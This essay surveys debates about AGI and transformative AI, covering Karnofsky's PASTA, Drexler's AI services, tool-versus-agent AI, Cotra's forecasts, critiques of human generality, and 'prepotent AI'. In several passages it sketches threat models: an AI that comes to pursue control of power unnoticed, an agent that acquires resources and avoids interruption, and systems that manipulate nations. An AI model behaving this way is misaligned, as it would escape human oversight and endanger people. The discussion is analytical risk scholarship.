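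In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky focused on the kind of transformative AI he thought mattered most, which he called PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or several. He wanted to rid the debate over AGI of what he considered unnecessary baggage, and wrote that "something narrower" would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

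He argues that progress is limited because new ideas come from people, whose number grows slowly. Earlier technologies helped researchers work faster but could not replace them. If AI could do the whole job, a company could make more researchers by copying software. Some of the copies could work on cheaper hardware and better AI, which would make still more copies possible. Progress could become explosive even if the machines were no cleverer than human scientists, because the number of researchers would keep growing.

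Karnofsky described two ways of building PASTA. Developers could train separate AIs to write papers, criticize designs, check for errors and judge originality, with "manager" AIs to assign the work. Or they could train AIs in broad skills, such as learning from a textbook and thinking of solutions, and let them learn science much as students do. He expected PASTA to emerge from many commercial products, each covering its own costs, rather than from a single deliberate project. Eventually some set of these products would be able to do all the research work that had once required a person.

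How much narrower PASTA is than AGI depends on how it is built. A set of specialized research programs would be narrower. But an AI that can learn any subject from a textbook is general in most senses of the word, even if it lacks practical skills such as cooking. Research also includes persuading funders, managing colleagues and repairing equipment, so "all the activities needed" may cover more of human ability than it first appears to.

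Either version could be dangerous. Suppose that during training a system gains control over more electric power whenever it advances technology. It might come to aim at controlling electric power rather than advancing technology, and its developers might not notice until it was very capable. People could also use PASTA to develop devastating biological weapons or robot armies. If Karnofsky is right, the threshold claim is false, because a collection of research systems could cause a catastrophe while lacking many human abilities. The idea of "prepotent AI" separates danger from human level more directly. It refers to AI whose deployment would transform humanity's situation in a way people could not stop or reverse.

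### Comprehensive AI services

PASTA could be a collection of systems, and Eric Drexler, who worked alongside Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had already built a theory of advanced AI around collections. He thought writers on superintelligence had modeled it on an idealized human decision maker, a single agent that plans how to achieve its goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started instead from how developers make AI and what people use it for.

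People mostly use AI for services, such as translation or image recognition. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service as an AI system that performs a task within limits on its results, time and resources. A service can still be superhuman. A translation system might benefit from knowing more history, chemistry and psychology than any person, but each job ends when the system produces the translated text. If developers train the system for quality and efficiency, any computation it uses to make plans for the world is wasted, and training will tend to remove it.

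Drexler next argues that if progress in AI lets people automate any human task bit by bit, they will also automate AI research, because it consists of human tasks. Researchers had already begun to do this by 2017, using programs to search for better network designs and training settings, although people still had to decide what the programs should search through. Each improvement adds to a common stock of methods, which developers use to build better research tools. This can lead to an intelligence explosion like the one Good described, but without any system rewriting itself.

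Developers can automate the creation of new services. This work includes interpreting what a customer wants, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, building and testing a system, and monitoring it in use. Once AI can do all of this, it can make a new service when a customer needs something that no existing service provides. The collection of services can then handle any task, even though each service does only one. Drexler called the collection *comprehensive AI services*, using "comprehensive" to describe the range of tasks it covers, as "general" does in AGI.

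Like the scientific community, the collection wouldn't be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, though it could do whatever a superintelligence could do for people.

Finally, advanced AI would not have to be an agent. Some services would be agents, such as the software that drives a car, but they would perform limited tasks. A collection of agents need not act like a single agent with one overall goal, just as a market need not follow a single plan even though the people in it have plans.

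| | Single general agent | Comprehensive AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Where the general ability lies | In one system | In the whole collection, which can build new services |
| How AI improves | The agent improves itself | Developers use AI tools to improve the shared technology |
| Goals | Lasting goals about the state of the world | Tasks with limits on time and resources |
| How learning relates to use | The agent learns as it acts | Developers pool experience from many copies, train on it, and release a stable version |
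| Typical danger | The agent acts against people to achieve its goals | People misuse services, or use them to build a dangerous agent |

Drexler therefore disagreed with the endpoint claim in an unusual way, since he expected AI to become fully general and go well beyond human level but did not think this required building an AGI. He also disputed the goal claim, arguing that a general agent would offer nothing of value that the services didn't. He thought people could build such agents, and that the services would make this easier. But he expected powerful services to come first, and hoped people would use some of them to constrain any dangerous agents that came later.

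He acknowledged that services could be dangerous. Criminals and armies could use them, companies could make seductive and addictive products, and the collection of services might start to behave like an agent. He thought the problem of what AI systems might choose to do was relatively tractable, which left the problem of how people might use them.

### Would people build agents anyway?

Drexler's view that agency is optional revived a dispute from 2012, when Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute seemed to ignore the difference between a tool and an agent.

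Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can follow or ignore it. In his scheme, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some objective. A tool then explains the result to its user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers who can separate the two steps can choose which kind of program to write. Karnofsky thought the steps could be separated in nearly all existing software, and that this should be the default expectation for AGI. He saw no reason to expect a tool to trick anyone, because it has no wants.

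He was still writing about AGI, and his proposal, which he called "tool-AGI", would have general ability without agency. Drexler went further by spreading the general ability across many systems.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) classified the proposed tool as a kind of "oracle" (an AI that only answers questions) that makes plans and does not modify itself. Karnofsky had denied that a tool was an oracle, because in the discussions he had read, an oracle was an agent with its own goals, which people hoped to contain by keeping it in a box.

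In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people would not be content with tool AIs, and gave an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If a person must approve a trading program's decisions and accounts for half the time each one takes, a faster program can at most double the speed of the whole process. The better AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. The person may also stop adding anything. When people and chess programs first played as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later the program did most of the playing and the person picked among its suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Customers also usually want a result, such as reaching their destination without driving, more than advice about how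 to get it.

The technical reason is that acting helps a system learn. A program that can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run or how long to think will do better than one that cannot. Predicting the moves in human games made AlphaGo about as good as a professional, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern added a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose only to communicate, so it can do whatever a tool can.

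The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, but people worry that it might not. The proof also compares only performance, and a company might accept slightly worse results from a system that is cheaper, easier to test or less likely to lead to lawsuits. Gwern acknowledged that regulation and fear of disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure to adopt them would always exist.

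Karnofsky had anticipated the argument that people would build agents to win a race for power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent for that reason would be unlikely to apply a theory of how to give it safe goals. He saw the remedy as security that would prevent people from launching such agents. This is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, which was working on such a theory, but in making it Karnofsky concedes that AI built as a tool may later become an agent.

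Drexler's critics also raised objections specific to his model. Shah agreed that comprehensive services would probably come before a general agent, but expected the agent to be better at most tasks once somebody could build one. He based this on recent work in computer vision and language processing, where researchers had repeatedly got better results by training one system to do a whole job than by designing each part of the job separately. The same seemed to be happening in robotics.

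Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked in the discussion below Shah's summary why there should be any time to prepare defences, since someone could build a general agent out of services, or use services to design one, as soon as the services were good enough. He also doubted that a bounded task would have bounded consequences. A planning service asked to cure cancer could return a plan that killed everyone, and a person in a hurry might connect the service to machines that carried out the plan before anyone had read it. Shah replied that the danger would then lie in the plan rather than the service, which should make it easier to spot, though he admitted he could not really say why. Dai did not think Drexler had argued convincingly that general agents would arrive much later than services, and Shah agreed that the arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone.

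Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), was more sympathetic. He compared AI services to a car, a crane and a gun. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built three separate machines that each did better. But he worried that some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and that people tackle them with common sense drawn from thousands of subjects. Agents might also be easier to train than services if the best way to produce common sense is to let an AI practise in a simulated world. And because minds choose what to look at, read and think about next, intelligence might be hard to separate from agency.

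### What language models changed

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report and judged that its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology was very different from anything he had expected.

The biggest surprise was that a single language model could translate, summarize, write programs and answer medical questions. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services. He conceded that this weakened one of his arguments against general agents, that they would be needlessly complicated to build. Shah's prediction was more accurate on this point.

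Cost helps to explain why. Suppose a company wants AI for a thousand tasks, and training a separate system for each costs $10 million, or $10 billion in total. If it instead spends $5 billion on one broad model and $1 million adapting it to each task, the total is $6 billion, and each further task costs $1 million rather than $10 million. Under these conditions, companies will build the broad model first. Any flaw in it may then appear in all thousand services, which one would not expect from Drexler's picture of separately developed systems.

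Other parts of his model fit better. Companies adapt broad models to particular roles and often combine several in one product, and Drexler pointed out that general ability makes such specialization easier. Learning and use are largely separate, since people usually talk to a version of a model that its developer has finished training. By 2023 developers were using language models to write training data and give feedback to other models, and by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of research at the leading laboratories. This is much closer to Drexler's automated research and development than to a lone machine rewriting its own code.

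Agency is the hardest part to score. The same language model can answer a question or, given access to a computer, spend hours on a project. So agency is optional, as Drexler thought, but companies have taken up the option on a large scale, as Gwern predicted. In 2023 Drexler himself considered general agents easier to reach than he had once believed, and likely to come, though he still saw no persuasive reason to want them. (Some researchers proposed in 2025 to build powerful AI without agency on purpose.)

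A defender of the services model could call a coding agent a service because its task has an end and its budget has a limit. This is true of a task that takes an afternoon. But the definition of a service sets no limit on how large a bounded task can be, and the argument that a bounded system won't make worrying plans depends on tight bounds. If someone gives an agent six months, a large budget and a vague instruction to increase sales, acquiring resources and avoiding interruption could both help it finish the job.

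Gwern's technical argument has a mixed record. Language models got most of their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how he thought a tool would learn, and they got much further that way than his essay suggests. Training by trial and error then made them better at mathematics, programming and acting in the world. But the models also learned something about agency from the text, because people wrote it and much of it describes people pursuing goals. Gwern later added in a note that he had thought the risk of a tool containing an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could imitate one.

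### The brain as a yardstick

Karnofsky had chosen the term "transformative AI" partly to avoid comparisons with the human mind, but Open Philanthropy returned to such comparisons when it tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote a long draft report that estimated the date from the amount of computation in biological systems, which she called "biological anchors". Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* introduces Cotra's report as a forecast of when "human-level AI" would arrive, then immediately gives its probabilities for transformative AI: 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

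Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and when somebody would be able to afford it. Nobody had trained such a model, so the cost couldn't be measured directly. Her main guess was that the model would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. As Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* explains, training costs more for bigger models and more complex tasks. Longer tasks also cost more to train for, because a system that learns by trial and error must finish each attempt before it gets feedback. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for tasks lasting from seconds to years. She based a much higher estimate on all the computation that animals' nervous systems had done during evolution.

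According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected how fast spending would grow, how fast the price of computation would fall, and how fast researchers would reduce the computation needed to train the same model.

The brain is a reasonable starting point because it is the only thing known to do all the work that people do. But it fits the definition of transformative AI badly, since a system that lacks many human abilities might still transform the world. Such a system might need much less computation than a brain, in which case the forecast would be too late. Karnofsky defended the method as a way to put bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it.

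Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected biology-based forecasts of AGI altogether. The essay is a dialogue that begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain does about ten trillion operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and so expected human-level AI at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but there was still no human-level AI.

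Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated the mistake in a more elaborate form. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. They use computation differently too. The amount an AI needs depends on how much its designers know, and nobody had a graph of that knowledge. He also thought that an estimate based on the methods of 2020 would be too high for any later date, because designers keep learning. In the dialogue, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy answers that the model already allows for better methods. Yudkowsky replies that developers would find a different route that nobody in 2020 knew about, and find it sooner, rather than merely do the same thing more efficiently.

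Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then, the 2050s no longer looked plausible as a central estimate, and forecasts have shortened since. He traced most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Later data put the figure at about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, and had assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She had acknowledged that she spent less time on this than on any other part of the model.

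Together, Cotra's assumptions implied that the effective computation available for training would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander describes the required increase as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. That would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's model was more complicated than this calculation, but another analyst put the newer growth figures into an updated version of it and got a date of 2030.

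Alexander thought Yudkowsky was partly right. No change of method had yet been large enough to make Cotra's measurements useless, and progress had been smoother than Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late. He had reasoned that either current methods would succeed early or somebody would invent better ones, and the first happened.

The corrected forecast's apparent success is weak evidence that the brain is a good yardstick for AI. At the growth rates of 2020 to 2025, overestimating the brain's computation tenfold would have delayed the predicted date by only about a year. The model could therefore give a good date even if the brain were a poor guide to what AI needs.

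## 2017 to 2022: the argument that human intelligence is not general

Forecasts based on the brain assume that human intelligence is general, so a machine with the same abilities would be general too. From 2017, several critics rejected this assumption. If they are right, "human-level general intelligence" combines two different standards, because a machine could match human abilities without being general.

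In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) objected to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's depiction of intelligence as a single line. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond most people, but it is less capable in other ways. Human intelligence is also a particular set of abilities, which evolved to keep our species alive on this planet.

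Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that AIs will not have general-purpose minds. He argued that engineers cannot optimize everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do each job worse than a tool made for that job. He expected future AIs to be "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not necessarily above us.

The first conclusion goes too far. Some comparisons are impossible when intelligence has many dimensions, but a machine that was better than people on every dimension would clearly be smarter, even without a common scale. Kelly predicted that no single machine would be better on all of them, because of trade-offs. Trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed, as with a penknife that has to fit in a pocket. A company that wants one AI to be good at both chess and translation can buy more computers.

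### Things people cannot learn

Yann LeCun said more bluntly that there is no such thing as AGI, because even human intelligence is very specialized. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes one of his examples. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order, all the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

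This is a thought experiment, but the reasoning is sound. The visual cortex is wired on the assumption that neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the picture. A learning program without that assumption would do equally well with scrambled and ordinary pictures, though it would probably need far more examples of either. So the assumption helps people learn to see, but it also limits the kinds of pictures they can learn to make sense of.

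Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, based a definition of generality on such cases. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, people are not general if a machine can learn even one thing that no person can. His examples include recovering a password from the sound of typing and telling from a retinal image whether someone smokes, both of which programs could already do. He suggests showing that a task is beyond people by estimating that an average person would need more than 120 years to learn it.

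Yampolskiy therefore separates human-level AI from AGI, which could learn everything that can be learned efficiently. He equates AGI with superintelligence, and says that the debate about how fast AI would get from AGI to superintelligence "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". But that leaves open how long AI would take to get from human level to what he calls AGI, which no definition can settle.

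### Three formal accounts of generality

Whether human intelligence counts as general depends on which tasks one includes and how much weight one gives each. Defining generality mathematically helps because the writer has to state both.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a puzzle. They score an agent π as follows:

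Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

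There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, and they wanted agents that do this to score higher.

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, scores very low on this measure because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward does better. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general.

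Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialized for handling information from the human senses, and wondered whether some learning programs might do about as well. Their formula ranks agents by how general they are, but doesn't set a score at which an agent becomes general.

One problem with the ranking is that K depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that a suitable choice of language can make any software agent optimal. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged the dependence, but thought that switching between simple languages would matter little for highly intelligent machines. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above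 100 bits, enough to store about twelve letters of ordinary text, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. The measure therefore mostly tests performance in very simple environments, although it was meant to cover all of them.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, uses a different weighting, in which every possible problem counts equally. Any two algorithms then perform equally well on average:

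Σ P(a, f) = Σ P(b, f)

Here f runs over all possible problems, and P(a, f) is how well algorithm a does on problem f.

For example, suppose a lamp is either on or off on each of four days, which gives 16 possible histories. Two forecasters see the first three days. Anna predicts that the lamp will stay as it was on the third day, and Ben predicts that it will change. Each is right in 8 of the 16 histories, which is no better than tossing a coin. Now suppose the lamp stays the same from one day to the next nine times out of ten. Anna is then right 90% of the time and Ben 10%. Anna's method is better only because it fits a pattern in the world.

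The theorem implies that people are not universal problem solvers, but it implies the same about every machine anyone could build. By its measure, a mathematician, a pocket calculator and the coin all perform equally well, so it cannot help to decide which is most general. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. That doesn't work, because the whole collection, including the method of choosing, is itself an algorithm.

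François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that testing skill is the wrong way to measure intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

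Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The score for each task is roughly:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution differs from what would have been enough for the training examples. Prior knowledge is the relevant information that the learner starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives. Chollet's full formula adds the choice of tasks:

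I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value people place on reaching it. The inner sum covers every course of training C that gets the learner to that level, and p(C) is its probability. GD, P and E are the difficulty, prior knowledge and experience.

Suppose two learners reach the same level on a task of difficulty 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 to get there and the other needs 0.5. The first scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 and the second scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, before multiplying by skill and value. The first learner is twice as intelligent on this task although their final skill is identical. (Chollet also published a set of visual puzzles, called ARC, as a test of this kind of efficiency.)

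On this definition, people are general within a scope. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved to run on the savanna but can also climb Everest, though they are unfit for nearly all of the universe. Minds that evolved for survival can likewise learn linear algebra, but they have odd gaps. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points, but they do worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest possible rules. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and effectively unable to do it in four.

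Chollet calls generality a spectrum and thinks that AGI "in an absolute sense" is an unsound goal. But he defends human tasks as a standard because they are the only ones people can meaningfully assess at present. He sees no reason why human efficiency should be the maximum. His definition of intelligence as efficient learning may be incomplete. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that such learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word.

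### From "not universal" to "not general"

LeCun and Yampolskiy both argue that human intelligence is not general because people cannot learn everything. This follows only if generality should be measured against all possible tasks, but most possible tasks are worthless.

Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible sets of answers. If a rule gives a yes or no verdict on each set, there are 2 to the power of about a million possible rules, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorizing the million verdicts, and being unable to do that is not a lack of any useful ability.

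The problems people meet are highly structured. Nearby things tend to be alike, and the laws of physics stay the same. Chollet points out that those laws make our universe a specialized environment, so the theorem's equal weighting does not describe it. Yampolskiy quotes work by Max Tegmark and others showing that neural networks succeed partly because certain exceptionally simple patterns are common in physics. A mind that expects such patterns will fail with a scrambled optic nerve, but it may do well at a huge range of the tasks it is likely to meet. A mind can therefore be broadly capable without being universal, and whether human minds are broadly capable is a factual question about what people can do.

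The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public argument about this in December 2025 between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human intelligence, which only seems general to us. He cited chess, at which "we suck". Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it is learning. But he said that brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines (idealized computers that can run any program) and can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

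The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker part of this reply. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but being able to run any program doesn't mean being able to discover the right one. Kelly had already objected in 2017 that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time. LeCun and three colleagues answer Hassabis in the same way in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

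LeCun's chess example also does little to show that human intelligence is not general. He and his colleagues are right that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human player ever, is good only by human standards, since ordinary programs play far better. But this concerns how well people play chess rather than the range of things they can do. Fast Company (2025) reports that many people in AI and neuroscience make this objection and say that people are clearly generalists compared with a calculator.

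Hassabis's point about inventing chess is harder to answer. Evolution did not select our ancestors for their ability to design aircraft, yet people design them. Much of the credit belongs to groups who worked over generations with writing and instruments. Chollet accepts that cooperation and tools make people more general, but he calls the increase incremental. Tools could help even in LeCun's example. The child with the scrambled nerve might never see well, but an engineer could write a program that worked out which fibres tend to fire together and used that to put the picture back in order.

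LeCun and his colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and doubt that an AI that does laundry as well as protein folding will beat a protein-folding specialist at its own task. One of their arguments is that when a finite amount of energy is divided among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero.

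That argument works only if learning one task doesn't help with another. The paper accepts that training on several tasks together can improve performance when they share structure, and can harm it when they compete for the same capacity. Language models have shown that many valuable tasks do share structure. The paper also allows for systems that send each query to a specialized component, and a user could reasonably call such a system general. AI that could exceed people at any human task would be broader than many definitions of AGI require. LeCun's disagreement with Hassabis is largely about the word "general".

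Bennett keeps the word but chooses a more modest standard, defining AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to set priorities, plan and run useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. This resembles Karnofsky's PASTA, except that PASTA could be a collection of narrower systems. Bennett ranks one system above another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. A person and a chess program can't be ranked this way, because each can do something the other can't. This makes precise Kelly's objection to placing intelligence on a single line. Bennett's definition of AGI doesn't specify which scientist to use as the standard, or with what equipment.

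### Is narrow AI a step towards general AI?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubted that AI was as close to human-level intelligence as people thought. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions, three of which bear on the endpoint claim.

The first is that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that any impressive program is a step towards AGI. Mitchell repeats a comparison by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. People had hailed Deep Blue, GPT-3 and IBM's question-answering system Watson as first steps towards AGI.

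Of her examples, Deep Blue's way of playing chess led to little outside similar games, but GPT-3's successors went on to write software and solve research problems in mathematics. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-3 could already attempt many kinds of task. Better performance by a narrow program is poor evidence that general AI is coming, but it is much stronger evidence when the program is broad.

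Another fallacy is to overlook that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, a pattern Bostrom had noted. Researchers at DeepMind called Go one of the most challenging domains, but Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which children play, was much harder for AI. Mitchell attributes the fallacy to people being largely unaware of how complex their own thinking is. If so, they will tend to underestimate what is left to do, because the abilities machines still lack are the ones people hardly notice using.

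Mitchell also rejects the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. Research on embodied cognition suggests that human thought depends on the body and emotions, and that these are closely integrated with common sense and a sense of self. She therefore doubts that a machine could have "pure intelligence" without these features. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop where she presented these ideas, warns against dismissing such features as quirks of human design, since any general intelligence might need them to some degree.

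Mitchell's argument conflicts with Kelly's view, because if every general intelligence needs something like emotions and a body, minds cannot vary as freely as he supposed, and the human mind is less of a special case. Language models count against the strongest version of Mitchell's argument, because they became good at a wide range of mental work without bodies. But they do not refute a weaker version, since they learned from text written by people with bodies.

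Mitchell used the same argument against Bostrom's imagined superintelligence that turns all of Earth's resources into paperclips, and against Stuart Russell's climate-control system that decides to eliminate people to reduce carbon dioxide. She thought such machines would have to be superintelligent while lacking basic common sense. However, a machine could understand that people would object and still not care. To rule that out, Mitchell needs to show that a machine which understands human values will come to share them. Even if understanding and sharing those values go together in people, they might not in a machine built differently.

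### Effects on the three claims

If abilities can vary independently, "human level" is not a unit of measurement, and it makes no sense to say that AI is 80% of the way there. Human performance can still be useful as a checklist because, as Chollet argues, people know how to judge human tasks and care about them.

The stronger endpoint claim, that progress stops or pauses at human level, becomes harder to believe. If human abilities are one bundle among many, there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at that one. The weaker version could still be true if it means that machines will eventually do everything people can do. They would pass people at different tasks in different years, as Grace expected, and there might be no agreed date when they reached human level.

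LeCun has a separate reason to doubt that today's methods will get that far. If a language model makes a mistake at each step with probability e, its chance of completing n steps without one is (1 − e)^n. With a 1% error rate and a thousand steps, that is about 1 in 23,000. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them ruins the result. Coding agents can run their programs, see what fails and fix it, so the formula is a poor guide to their performance on long projects. LeCun's argument is about particular systems, and he and Hassabis disagreed less about those than their quarrel suggested. According to Fortune (2026), both said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" it.

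Without a single scale of intelligence, the threshold claim cannot name one point at which catastrophic risk would begin. This does not make AI safe. LeCun is relaxed about superintelligence for a different reason, which is that he thinks being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that even if intelligence is only a messy collection of methods for particular tasks, a machine that had mastered the human collection would clearly still be dangerous. Yampolskiy (2020) goes further, saying that AI need only be superior to people in a few strategic domains to be dangerous.

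The argument counts against the goal claim if the goal is a mind that can learn literally anything, since no finite machine could do that. It also gives a reason not to copy people too closely, since people do some valuable tasks badly or not at all. But it gives no reason to avoid broad capability, which LeCun, Chollet and Bennett all include in the standards they propose. Whether anyone should build broadly capable machines depends on what the machines would do and who would control them, far more than on the limits of human intelligence.

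## 2019 to 2026: how AI could cause catastrophe without reaching human level

Yampolskiy thought AI would be dangerous if it surpassed people in a few strategic domains. If he is right, the threshold claim is false. But someone who makes this argument needs to say which domains would be enough and how the catastrophe would happen. Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, had tried to do so in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long report for AI researchers. They argued that AI could cause human extinction without being human-level, general or superintelligent.

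### Prepotent AI

Their name for the AI they were worried about is *prepotent AI*. A system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- The transformation is at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if all of them agreed that they should.

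Prepotent AI is therefore roughly what Karnofsky called transformative AI, with the added condition that people cannot stop the transformation. Changing its form does not count as stopping it. The word "system" covers any collection of automated decision-makers, whether or not they cooperate or share an owner. An economy of competing programs could be prepotent even if people could easily switch off any one program.

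A prepotent system could in principle look after people well. Critch and Krueger call it misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment, and they expect such systems to be misaligned unless developers work hard to prevent it. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, whereas machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. A system that kept changing the planet without protecting these conditions would probably make one of them fail eventually, even though any particular way this could happen is unlikely.

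Part of this reasoning is that most possible states of the Earth would kill us. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, distrusts inferences of this kind. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet nobody builds them that way. He was discussing the goals AI might have, but the same applies to AI's effects on the Earth, since developers do not choose designs at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the risk depends on how hard developers try, and do not claim to know how much effort would be enough.

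They describe three abilities that might make a system prepotent. The first is technological autonomy, which means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers in independent research. Such a system could expand its activities until people were as helpless against it as wild animals are against human industry. The second is replicating and consuming resources too fast for people to intervene. A virus can kill a large animal this way without being more intelligent, because it only has to get past the immune system, which is a narrow problem. The third is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. As a precedent, they cite the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to the words of one influential man at a time of geopolitical unrest.

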